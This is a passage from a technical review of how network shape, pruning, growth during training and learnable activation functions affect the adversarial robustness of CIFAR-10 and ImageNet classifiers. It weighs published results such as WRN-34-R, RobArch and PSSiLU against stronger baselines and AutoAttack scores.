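Narrowing the last stage works better than shortening it. With width multipliers of 10, 10 and 4 for the three stages, the network has 17.05 million parameters and scored 54.99% against 20-step PGD, compared with about 52% for the standard network. By the same arithmetic, it also needs about 28% less computation. But a network with the last stage removed altogether scored two points lower than the standard network. Combining the best depths with the best widths did no better than using the 10-10-4 widths alone.

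Huang, Wang and colleagues ranked the 125 networks with PGD only. They used AutoAttack on a smaller set of networks that follow the 10-10-4 proportions. The main one, WRN-34-R, has multipliers of 20, 20 and 8 and 68.1 million parameters. They compared it with a standard WRN-34-12, which has 66.5 million. They trained both in several ways, including MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

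| Training | 20-step PGD, WRN-34-12 | 20-step PGD, WRN-34-R | AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.09% | 55.35% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 56.01% | 57.66% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 57.95% | 59.13% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | 65.56% | 66.51% | 60.96% | 61.56% |

The reshaped network does better in every comparison, so its advantage is real, but under plain adversarial training it shrinks from 2.26 points against PGD to 0.85 against AutoAttack. The search of 125 networks used the same training method, so AutoAttack could well reorder networks whose PGD scores are a point or two apart. The shallow last stages of the top five networks are therefore better evidence than the exact rank of any one network.

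The comparison also matches parameters but not computation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) later counted 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. When they retrained both with TRADES, WRN-34-R scored 1.26 points higher under AutoAttack. It scored 0.60 points higher than a standard WRN-46-14, which needs almost as much computation and has nearly twice as many parameters. About half of the advantage in the original comparison may therefore come from the extra computation.

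### Why the Lipschitz bound does not explain the result

Huang, Wang and colleagues explained their findings with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose a network has n layers, layer j has h_j units, and its weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_j. With activation functions such as ReLU, the expected constant is at most

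$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

A layer with 100 units in and out contributes a factor of 20σ, and one with 400 contributes 40σ. These factors multiply, so the bound grows exponentially with depth when each factor exceeds 1. Wider and deeper networks would then be less stable, and adversarial training would have to balance capacity against stability.

The argument treats trained weights as independent random numbers, but training fits them to the data and to one another. Huang, Wang and colleagues plotted the weights of some trained layers to check that they were roughly Gaussian, but weights can have a Gaussian distribution without being independent. The effect of width also depends on holding σ fixed, whereas standard initialisation methods make σ smaller in wider layers, in proportion to 1/√h. With σ = 0.1 for 100 units and 0.05 for 400, both layers contribute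 a factor of 2, so width has no effect on the bound. The bound is again only an upper limit, so it can rise without the network becoming more sensitive.

The bound does not justify shrinking the last stage in particular. The version for convolutional layers also depends on image resolution, which is 32 × 32 in the first stage and 8 × 8 in the last. If all weights have the same spread σ, a typical layer of WRN-34-10 contributes a factor of about 784σ in the first stage, 537σ in the second and 354σ in the third. Removing a block from the first stage would therefore lower the bound most, but in the experiments doing so made the network less robust.

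Huang, Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity directly. They used PGD to find how far the output could move relative to the change in the input, and averaged this over the test images. Narrowing the last stage lowered sensitivity and raised stability. Narrowing the first stage did not lower the sensitivity of the whole network, and narrowing the second stage lowered it without improving robustness. Low sensitivity may partly explain why a small last stage helps, but it is not enough by itself to make a network more robust.

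### Deep and narrow networks

Wide residual networks (WRNs) became the standard for adversarial training because they are wide, but larger architecture searches published in 2023 suggest that they are too wide for their depth.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained 343 networks with different depths per stage and 512 with different widths, all on CIFAR-10. Like the earlier study, they found that the most robust networks had a small last stage. Their rule sets the depths of the three stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and the width multipliers in the ratio 2:2.5:1. They then held computation fixed and varied the balance between depth and width. Robustness peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the width multipliers was 7:3, and it fell quickly beyond that. In WRN-28-10 this ratio is 12:30. Their smallest recommended network has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with width multipliers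 of 5, 7 and 3.

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, keeping the parameter count at about 26 million, the same as the standard ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1, and it raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at a limit of 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33% without changing the width of any stage. Here too the last stage is very shallow, but the number of blocks increases from the first stage to the third instead of being equal in the first two.

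Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, turned this into a single number. For every stage except the last, they divide the number of channels by the number of blocks, and they average the results. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in its first three stages, so its ratio is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. Among randomly generated networks with three to six stages, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The same formula applies to the CIFAR-10 networks:

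| Network | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 60 |
| WRN-34-10, with or without the narrow last stage | 48 |
| The 9-7-1 network | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 32 |
| WRNs built by the rule of Huang, Lu and colleagues | 10.9 to 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 as redesigned in *Robust Principles* | 9 |

All four network sizes that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommended, using a rule derived on CIFAR-10, fall inside the range later found on ImageNet. The two groups used different data, attacks and training methods, so their agreement is good evidence that standard networks are too wide for their depth. The best networks from the 2021 search fall well outside the range, but that search never made the first two stages deeper than nine blocks and did not vary the width and depth of those stages together.

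The depth beyond which robustness falls may depend on the training method. Peng and colleagues used fast adversarial training, with a one-step attack, for the searches in both of their papers. In *RobArch*, making the network deeper and narrower helped until training suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. Multi-step training is much less prone to this. But Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with TRADES and also found that too much depth lowers robustness, so one-step training cannot be the only reason for a limit.

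The AutoAttack results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of shape. On CIFAR-10, the smallest network of Huang, Lu and colleagues scored 54.42% with 19.2 million parameters. WRN-28-10, which uses about the same amount of computation, scored 51.66% with 36.5 million. But the smaller network also has a redesigned block, which could account for some of the difference. Huang, Lu and colleagues reported a gain of about two points from changing the shape alone, but they measured it with a 40-step attack that is weaker than AutoAttack.

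On ImageNet, the complete redesign of ResNet-50 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. It combined the new shape with a different first layer, extra modules that rescale channels, and a smooth activation function. *Robust Principles* adds these changes one at a time and measures each with ten-step PGD. The new shape contributed 3.28 of the 9.06 points gained while barely changing the parameter count, and the spread over repeated runs was 0.15 points or less. The two papers report identical AutoAttack scores for networks of the same three sizes, so they should count as one result rather than a replication.

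### Removing capacity after training

If where parameters go matters more than how many there are, pruning should be able to remove many weights from a large network without much loss of robustness. Pruning also helps answer a question that the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues left open, whether very small networks fail because no robust solution fits in them.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, pruned networks during adversarial training. Their method keeps two copies of the weights and updates them in turn. It trains the first on attacked images, with a penalty for moving away from the second, then rebuilds the second from the first by keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the rest to zero. The copies gradually converge, and the program can then delete the zeroed filters. Removing whole filters leaves an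 ordinary smaller network that one could also train from scratch.

On MNIST, the smallest network Ye, Xu and colleagues tested reached 98.25% clean accuracy and 0% under attack with ordinary training. Adversarial training from scratch gave 11.35% on both measures. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are ones, so the network was almost certainly predicting the same class for every image. When they instead started with a network four times as wide and pruned it to the same small size, it reached 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% under attack.

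The pruned network of Ye, Xu and colleagues is robust and has the same architecture as the small network that failed when trained from scratch. They attributed that failure to a lack of capacity, but both networks can represent the same functions, so a robust solution existed and training from scratch did not find it. The extra filters helped during training but were unnecessary afterwards, as the mostly unused first layer in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had already suggested. Raising the perturbation limit gradually, as Liu and colleagues did, might also have allowed the small network to train successfully.

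Starting the small network from the large network's initial weights did not make it both accurate and robust. In ordinary training, by contrast, earlier research had found that a small network trained from scratch often does as well as a pruned one. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review of the field, repeats the conclusion that a network adversarially trained from scratch can be less accurate and robust than a pruned network of comparable size.

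*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) summarises experiments with this kind of method on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Robustness fell as pruning removed more weights, but a pruned large network was still more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of parameters. Ye, Xu and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than normally trained ones, which probably makes them harder to prune.

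The size of these effects is uncertain because researchers have tested pruned networks unevenly. According to the survey *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), some methods have AutoAttack results and others do not, and nearly all papers test at a single perturbation limit. A weak attack cannot explain the gap between 11% and 89% on MNIST, because the network trained from scratch also failed on unaltered images. Smaller differences between pruning methods are less certain.

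### Adding capacity during training

A network can also start small and grow during training. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the network's eight blocks begins with a quarter of the usual number of channels between its two convolutional layers. At intervals during training, GRAPE widens one block by about 15%, and ten of these steps bring a block to its normal width. The new channels start with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding them doesn't initially change the network's output, and the network learns to use them as training continues.

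To choose which block to widen, GRAPE estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses on attacked images. It computes the singular values of the block's outputs for a batch of images, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and scales them to shares p_i that sum to 1. The effective number of directions is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four equal shares give r = 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. The program divides each block's r by the number of channels inside the block and widens the block with the highest result, on the assumption that this block uses its channels most heavily.

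GRAPE also adds a stabilising term to the loss, which favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights shift slightly. Ye, Zhou and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately:

| Method | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full network from the start | 100% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | 75% | 53.28% |
| Full network from the start, stabilised | 100% | 56.05% |
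| Growth in a fixed order, stabilised | 100% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, stabilised (GRAPE) | 79% | 56.94% |

GRAPE gains 5.24 points in total, and 4.35 of them come from stabilisation alone, without any change to the network. The fairest test of growth compares the third and fourth rows, where both networks end up as an ordinary ResNet-18. Growing the network added 0.47 points in that comparison. Guiding the growth added another 0.42 points and used about a fifth fewer parameters, with almost the same computation. These effects are small, and the paper gives only one figure per method. Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs on a larger network varied by about 0.23 points. Ye, Zhou and colleagues left tests with AutoAttack and on larger datasets to future work.

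So far, the evidence that the path of training matters is much stronger for pruning than for growth. GRAPE suggests that training need not begin with the full network, but even its quarter-width starting point has a few million parameters, far more than the MNIST networks that collapsed.

### What size still adds

Someone who favors large networks could accept most of these findings and still argue that, for any reasonable shape, the larger version is more robust. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, width 10 beat width 5 by 0.82 points when each width had its own λ, and both were far ahead of width 1. With extra training images, their method reached 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-28-10 and 61.84% for a version twice as wide.

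The improved shapes also do better when they are larger. The table below gives results for three of them, each at two sizes. The first two rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for ImageNet, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Design | Smaller version | Larger version | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-4 widths, Huang, Wang and colleagues | 4.3 million: 54.07% | 68.1 million: 55.35% | 20-step PGD |
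| Deep and narrow, Huang, Lu and colleagues | 19.2 million: 54.42% | 147 million: 56.29% | AutoAttack |
| Deep and narrow, *RobArch* | 26 million: 44.14% | 104 million: 48.94% | AutoAttack |

On CIFAR-10, 16 times as many parameters added only 1.3 points in the first row. Shrinking the smaller network in that row to 1.07 million parameters lowered the score by more than three points, so size matters a good deal among the smallest networks. On ImageNet, a fourfold increase added 4.8 points. Size may also matter more than the architecture-search papers suggest. Huang, Lu and colleagues wrote that depth and robustness had no substantial correlation, yet the rank correlation in their depth experiment was 0.56. Ignoring ties, this means that the deeper network was more robust in nearly four pairs out of five. For width, the correlation was 0.22, or about three pairs in five.

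The best place for new parameters also depends on the model's size. In *RobArch*, growing the model from 26 to 46 million parameters raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by 2.18 points when the parameters went into depth and by 1.55 when they went into width. From 46 to 104 million, extra width added 1.75 points, while the better of two deeper designs added 1.03.

*Robust Principles* reports that a redesigned network matched a much larger one on CIFAR-10 with one million generated training images. The redesigned WRN-28-10, with 37 million parameters, scored 65.11% under AutoAttack, while a standard WRN-70-16 with 267 million scored 65.02%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new proportions, because the redesign also made other changes to the blocks, but a sevenfold difference in parameters is large enough to take the result seriously.

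The same redesign helped less in larger networks and with more data. It added 3.45 points to WRN-28-10 and 1.31 to WRN-70-16. With 50 million generated images, it added only 0.38 points to WRN-70-16, from 70.69% to 71.07%. A better shape seems to help most when the network is small or the data are limited. Most of the architecture searches used small datasets or a fixed parameter budget, conditions in which shape would look most important.

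## The case for adding parameters through the activation function

The architecture searches moved weights from one stage of a network to another. Dai and colleagues instead added parameters to the activation function. They use "capacity" to mean both the number of parameters and the set of functions a network can represent, and they expected a learnable activation function to increase both. In their best-known result, two learnable numbers gave ResNet-18 most of the robustness that 25.3 million extra weights would have brought.

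That result is unusual even among their own experiments. A smooth activation function with a learnable shape generally beat ReLU by one or two points when the network had extra training images. The function behind the best-known result beat ReLU by much more in two settings but did worse than it in another.

### Seven adjustable functions

Dai and colleagues wanted to know which part of ReLU's shape matters for robustness: its output on negative inputs, its kink at zero or its output on positive inputs. They chose six functions that each vary one part and added a seventh of their own that varies two. As before, σ is the sigmoid function.

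| Function | Formula | What the parameter controls |
|---|---|---|
| PReLU | αx for x ≤ 0; x for x > 0 | slope on negative inputs |
| PELU | α(eˣ − 1) for x ≤ 0; x for x > 0 | level the output approaches on negative inputs |
| PSiLU | x · σ(αx) | sharpness of the bend at zero |
| PSoftplus | log(1 + e^(αx)) / α | sharpness of the bend at zero |
| PReLU+ | 0 for x ≤ 0; αx for x > 0 | slope on positive inputs |
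| ReBLU | 0 for x ≤ 0; α(√(x² + 1) − 1) + x for x > 0 | how much the slope increases on positive inputs |
| PSSiLU | x(σ(αx) − β)/(1 − β) | α: sharpness at zero; β: output on negative inputs |

All seven activation functions can match ReLU or come very close to it. PReLU, PELU and ReBLU equal ReLU when α is 0, and PReLU+ equals it when α is 1. PSiLU and PSoftplus approach it as α grows, because their curvatures at zero are α/2 and α/4, respectively. A network that learns α could therefore end up with a function very close to ReLU if no other shape worked better.

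PReLU+ is useful as a control. Its parameter α multiplies each unit's output, which the next layer's weights can already do. A unit with α = 2 feeding a weight of 3 has the same effect as a ReLU unit feeding a weight of 6. Dai and colleagues pointed out that PReLU+ and ReLU networks can therefore represent the same functions, so any difference between their scores must come from training.

PSSiLU (parametric shifted SiLU) multiplies its input x by (σ(αx) − β)/(1 − β), where σ is the sigmoid and α and β are parameters. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the sigmoid of an input of 2 is 0.881. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.581, dividing by 0.7 gives 0.830, and multiplying by the input gives 1.66. For an input of −2, the sigmoid is 0.119, and the same steps give −0.181, −0.258 and a positive output of 0.52. The table shows how α and β change the function's shape.

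| α | β | Output at −4 | at −2 | at −1 | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (SiLU) | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Raising α brings the function closer to ReLU, or to a tilted V if β is above zero. Raising β makes the output grow as the input becomes more negative. For very negative inputs, the slope is close to −β/(1 − β), which is −0.43 for β = 0.3, −1 for β = 0.5 and −9 for β = 0.9. Small changes in β can therefore change the function drastically, which caused trouble in training.

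### How the experiments worked

Dai and colleagues replaced every ReLU in ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 with one of these functions. They used adversarial training with ten-step PGD to learn the weights and the shared activation parameters together. PSSiLU has two such parameters, and each of the other functions has one. Each function started with the shape of a familiar fixed activation. For example, PSiLU and PSSiLU both started as SiLU.

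Each network was trained once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with six million generated images added, labelled by a separate classifier. The perturbation limit was 0.031, just below 8/255. The final test used AutoAttack, which makes the comparison much more trustworthy than one based on PGD.

Most scores come from a single run with a fixed random seed, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The training procedure also kept the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images, instead of on a separate set. This probably raises all the scores slightly, and it may favor networks whose accuracy fluctuates more.

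### Results with generated images

The results with six million generated images are the main evidence for adding parameters to the activation function. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Activation function | Added parameters | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 53.67% | 59.27% |
| PReLU | 1 | 53.66% | 58.74% |
| PELU | 1 | 53.29% | 58.90% |
| PReLU+ | 1 | 54.09% | 59.13% |
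| ReBLU | 1 | 54.21% | 59.62% |
| PSiLU | 1 | 55.20% | 60.37% |
| PSoftplus | 1 | 56.78% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 2 | 58.21% | 61.96% |

PSSiLU achieves higher robust accuracy than ReLU, by 4.54 points on ResNet-18 and 2.69 points on WRN-28-10. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also higher, by 1.96 and 1.10 points respectively.

The number of added parameters does not explain the ranking. PReLU and PSoftplus each add one parameter, but on ResNet-18 PSoftplus gains 3.11 points while PReLU gains nothing. Only the three smooth functions, PSiLU, PSoftplus and PSSiLU, improve clearly on ReLU. PReLU+ differs from ReLU by 0.42 points on one network and 0.14 on the other, which shows roughly how much two scores can differ when the function class is the same. The gains from ReBLU are about that size.

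Dai and colleagues' October 2021 preprint includes results for several other settings. Their 2022 workshop paper leaves these out, but they are important for judging how far the gains extend. VGG-16 is the older convolutional network mentioned earlier, and the extra photographs in the last two rows are real. The row marked "total change" uses an attack that limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to 0.5, so it can change a few colour values a lot.

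| Network and training | Extra images | ReLU | PSiLU | PSSiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 6 million generated | 53.67% | 55.20% | 58.21% |
| WRN-28-10, PGD | 6 million generated | 59.27% | 60.37% | 61.96% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 6 million generated | 56.2% | 58.1% | 57.9% |
| VGG-16, PGD | 6 million generated | 51.3% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| WRN-28-10, PGD, total change | 6 million generated | 74.4% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
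| WRN-28-10, PGD | 500,000 photographs | 55.5% | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16, PGD | 500,000 photographs | 46.7% | 48.1% | 47.8% |

PSiLU beats ReLU in every row, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. PSSiLU beats PSiLU only in the first two rows, the two settings in the workshop paper. In the other five it does slightly worse than PSiLU, except on WRN-28-10 with real photographs, where it does much worse and falls 1.7 points below ReLU.

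One learnable parameter for the sharpness of a smooth activation function gives a modest and fairly dependable benefit when training uses extra images. PSSiLU's much larger gain on ResNet-18, 4.54 points, is too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs, but it depends on the setting. The same network with the same generated images gained 1.7 points under TRADES.

### Two parameters against 25.3 million weights

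In the preprint, ResNet-18 scored 53.67% and WRN-28-10 scored 59.27% when both used ReLU and the generated images. WRN-28-10 has 25.3 million more parameters. Replacing ReLU with PSSiLU raised ResNet-18 to 58.21%, closing 81% of the 5.60-point gap with two extra parameters. In the workshop paper, Dai and colleagues made the point less precisely, writing that earlier work had needed millions of extra parameters in width and depth to gain one or two points.

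The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that two activation parameters can replace 25.3 million weights. If they could, going from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 should add little when both networks use PSSiLU. It still adds 3.75 points, about two thirds of what it adds with ReLU. The benefits of the two kinds of parameter partly overlap, and a network can gain from both.

WRN-28-10 also gains less robustness from its weights than a better-designed network could. The deeper and narrower network of Huang, Lu and colleagues beat it by almost three points with about half as many parameters. If researchers placed the extra weights better, fewer than 25.3 million would probably match the gain from PSSiLU.

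The share of the gap that PSSiLU closes also depends heavily on the data, so the claim that "two parameters replace most of 25 million" applies to only one column of one table. Without generated images, ReLU reaches 48.46% on ResNet-18 and 51.95% on WRN-28-10 in the workshop paper, a gap of 3.49 points. PSSiLU closes 0.81 points of that gap, or 23%, and PSiLU closes 1.18 points.

### How the ReLU baselines changed

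The preprint and the workshop paper have the same title and the same main claim, but the results without extra images are very different. These are the AutoAttack scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone:

| Activation function | ResNet-18, 2021 | ResNet-18, 2022 | WRN-28-10, 2021 | WRN-28-10, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 48.46% | 45.98% | 51.95% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 47.41% | 47.51% | 48.39% |
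| PSiLU | 45.45% | 49.64% | 47.03% | 51.92% |
| PSoftplus | 44.48% | 49.28% | 46.68% | 52.74% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 49.27% | 48.26% | 51.47% |

The ReLU scores rose by 3.88 points on ResNet-18 and 5.97 on WRN-28-10 between the preprint and the workshop paper, probably because the learning rate schedule changed. In the preprint, the rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. The workshop paper describes a rate that drops by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Rice and colleagues had found that robust accuracy peaks shortly after the first such drop, so a procedure that keeps the best version of the network would benefit from this schedule.

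The newer baseline is more believable. Gowal and colleagues had obtained 50.80% with a WRN-28-10 on the same data, nearly five points above the first ReLU score and about one point below the second. The first experiments evidently compared the new functions with poorly trained ReLU networks. On WRN-28-10, training the same ReLU network better raised its score by more than the 5.60 points that separated the two network sizes in the preprint's comparison.

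PSSiLU's advantage on WRN-28-10 disappears with the stronger baseline. It led ReLU by 2.28 points in the 2021 preprint (48.26% to 45.98%) but trails it by 0.48 points in the 2022 workshop paper. The workshop paper's text still states that PSSiLU improves on ReLU by 2.28 points without extra data, a claim almost certainly left over from the preprint.

Without extra images, the gains are small. On ResNet-18, the three smooth learnable functions beat ReLU by 0.81 to 1.18 points. On WRN-28-10, PSoftplus beats ReLU by 0.79 points and PSiLU matches it.

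The scores with generated images hardly changed between versions. All the WRN-28-10 scores are identical to two decimal places, as are the ReLU and PSSiLU scores on ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues apparently did not retrain these networks, so the gains of 4.54 and 2.69 points are still measured against the original ReLU baselines. Six million extra images should reduce overfitting and make the learning-rate schedule less important, but better training might still have raised those baselines. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from a related project involving Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, which scored 55.54% after training with about ten million generated images. PSSiLU would score 2.7 points higher, though the comparison is loose because the amount of generated data differs.

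A few entries in the newer table also seem to have been carried over from the earlier version. PReLU+ on WRN-28-10 has a robust accuracy of 45.05% in both versions, although its clean accuracy rose from 81.71% to 87.18%. If correct, the 2022 figures would put PReLU+ almost seven points below a ReLU network with the same function class. It seems safer not to rely on that entry.

### Negative inputs

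Dai and colleagues based PSSiLU's design on experiments in the preprint that used no adversarial training. They trained ordinary networks with each activation function held at a fixed shape, then measured how hard it was to find adversarial examples. They used two measures, the smallest change with which a four-step PGD attack succeeded and accuracy under Square Attack with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Both included only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

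Networks did better on these measures when the activation function gave positive outputs for negative inputs and had a sharp but smooth bend at zero. PSSiLU has both properties, with β controlling the first and α the second. Raising β to about 0.3 improved the scores, but raising it further helped little.

Networks trained only on unaltered images have almost no robustness to measure. Those trained by Mądry and colleagues kept at most 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An attack limited to four steps or few queries may fail on such a network because the search is harder, even though a stronger attack would succeed. The first experiments therefore showed which activation shapes obstruct weak attacks on undefended networks, and those results may not carry over to adversarial training.

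Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment more rigorously for the workshop paper. They trained ResNet-18 adversarially at each fixed shape, tested it with AutoAttack and averaged over three runs. This time the finding on negative inputs reversed. Accuracy with PReLU and PELU ranged from about 44% to 48%, and was highest at α = 0, where both functions equal ReLU and output zero for every negative input. The second parameter of PSSiLU had therefore been added to produce nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which turned out to be harmful.

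The finding on curvature was better supported. SiLU scored about 47.5%, Softplus 44% and ReLU 48%, while the best settings of PSiLU and PSoftplus exceeded 49%. Those settings had more curvature than SiLU or Softplus but less than ReLU, whose curvature is unbounded. ReBLU also improved as α rose above zero. A positive α makes its slope on positive inputs increase from 1 towards 1 + α.

When training chose the parameters itself, it handled curvature well and negative inputs badly. In the networks trained without extra images, these were the learned values of α:

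| Function | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | Activation curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU | −0.41 | −0.46 | unbounded |
| PELU | −0.40 | −0.54 | unbounded |
| PSiLU | 9.38 | 10.90 | 4.7 and 5.5 |
| PSoftplus | 27.34 | 39.77 | 6.8 and 9.9 |
| PReLU+ | −3.24 | 5.93 | unbounded |
| ReBLU | 4.10 | 3.55 | unbounded |

The four curvatures for PSiLU and PSoftplus all fall between 4 and 10, the range that Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) later found best by testing fixed shapes in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. The agreement is imperfect, because the best fixed α for PSiLU in Dai and colleagues' experiments was about 5, roughly half the learned value.

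Training moved PReLU and PELU away from their best setting. Both ended with a negative α, which gives positive outputs on negative inputs, and both scored below ReLU even though they could have taken ReLU's shape. Training adjusts α to reduce the loss on the training images, and a shape that fits those images better may generalise worse. This weakens the argument for learnable activation functions, since their appeal is that nobody has to find the right shape by hand.

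### Dependence on extra data and a penalty

Dai and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that learnable activation functions needed extra data, in this case generated images. Networks with these functions reached higher robust accuracy on the training images than networks with fixed ones, but without the generated images the advantage did not carry over to the test images. On ResNet-18, PELU scored 3.20 points below ELU, its fixed counterpart, with CIFAR-10 alone, and 1.70 points above it with the generated images added. Dai and colleagues also noted that for larger datasets such as ImageNet, the generative models of the time could not produce images that helped adversarial training.

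Part of this dependence probably came from the poor training schedule. In the workshop paper, PSiLU beats SiLU by 2.23 points on ResNet-18 and 3.53 on WRN-28-10 without generated images. So a learnable shape can help on a small dataset, at least compared with the fixed smooth function it starts from. But PSSiLU's large advantage over ReLU appears only with the generated images.

The other limitation was that training needed a penalty, or regularisation, to limit β. The training procedure added λ|β| to the loss, with λ = 10, and capped how much each update could change β. Dai and colleagues tried several values of λ on ResNet-18. Even λ = 0.1 gave much better accuracy under AutoAttack than no penalty, and λ = 10 worked best. ReLU has no such setting to tune, so this tuning gave PSSiLU a further small advantage in the ResNet-18 comparison.

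The penalty drove the learned β to zero, which turns PSSiLU into PSiLU. Yet with generated images, PSSiLU scored 3.01 points higher than PSiLU on ResNet-18 and 1.59 higher on WRN-28-10. Because the finished networks used the same kind of activation function but had reached it differently during training, Dai and colleagues suggested that the extra parameter helps optimisation.

In a related experiment, Dai and colleagues fixed β at 0.3 and let only α vary. With generated images, ResNet-18 scored 56.8%, compared with 53.7% for ReLU and 58.2% for the version that learned β. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it scored 42.7%, below ReLU's 44.6% in the same round of experiments. An activation function with clearly positive outputs on negative inputs can evidently do well when there is plenty of data. In their later workshop paper, they listed explaining such effects as the main open problem.

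### A test on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues independently tested three of the functions while redesigning ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They replaced ReLU with each function in the standard network and trained each version with fast adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
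| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 30.38% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% |
| PSiLU | 56.38% | 33.76% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |

The smooth learnable functions beat ReLU here too, by 1.63 and 3.17 points, and PReLU again brings no benefit. But SiLU, which has no learnable parameters, does better than both smooth learnable functions. Peng and colleagues therefore recommended fixed smooth functions, which are simpler and gave more consistent results.

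Their training used a one-step attack and their comparison of functions relied on PGD, so the 0.31-point gap between SiLU and PSiLU may not mean much. But the preprint gives some independent support for the ranking. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18's scores under AutoAttack followed the same order as in the larger test, with 60.5% for ReLU, 61.2% for PSSiLU, 62.4% for PSiLU and 64.1% for SiLU. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, however, SiLU scored 4.17 points below ReLU on WRN-28-10 and PSSiLU came first. Whether a learnable parameter improves on a fixed smooth function seems to depend on the dataset, and the evidence from larger photographs suggests it does not.

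### Where 61.96% stands now

Dai and colleagues described their WRN-28-10 with PSSiLU as the best on RobustBench among networks of that architecture trained without extra photographs. The leaderboard lists its robust accuracy as 61.55% instead of the reported 61.96%, probably because the leaderboard uses a perturbation limit of exactly 8/255. Two other entries from 2021 with the same architecture and one million generated images score 60.73% and 60.97%, so the margin was under one point.

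Later results have far surpassed it. As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked it 26th on CIFAR-10, and the leaderboard's best WRN-28-10 had reached 67.73% with 20 million generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* raised this to 67.86% by also training the classifier to match the internal features of an image generator. The top entry, a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, scored 73.71%.

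Better generated images account for much of this progress. The same paper lists a WRN-28-10 at 63.35% after training with one million images from a newer generator, which is more than PSSiLU achieved with six million older images. The newer training run was also twice as long, so the images may not explain the whole improvement. There has also been no shift towards learnable activation functions near the top of the leaderboard. Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16, in fourth place with 71.07%, uses plain SiLU.

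## What has been proved about the number of parameters robustness needs

Theorems published since 2019 show that a model needs a minimum capacity to fit noisy training labels with a function whose output changes slowly as its input changes. Most of them measure capacity by the number of parameters, and one measures it by the richness of the function class. This task is narrower than adversarial training, so the theorems don't necessarily conflict with the large gain that Dai and colleagues got from two activation parameters.

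### One neuron per training example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered a simple case in which n points are scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. A two-layer network can fit all the labels with roughly n/d neurons. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k).

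With n/d neurons, the Lipschitz constant would then be at least of order √d. Keeping it fixed as d grows would take about n neurons, which is d times as many.

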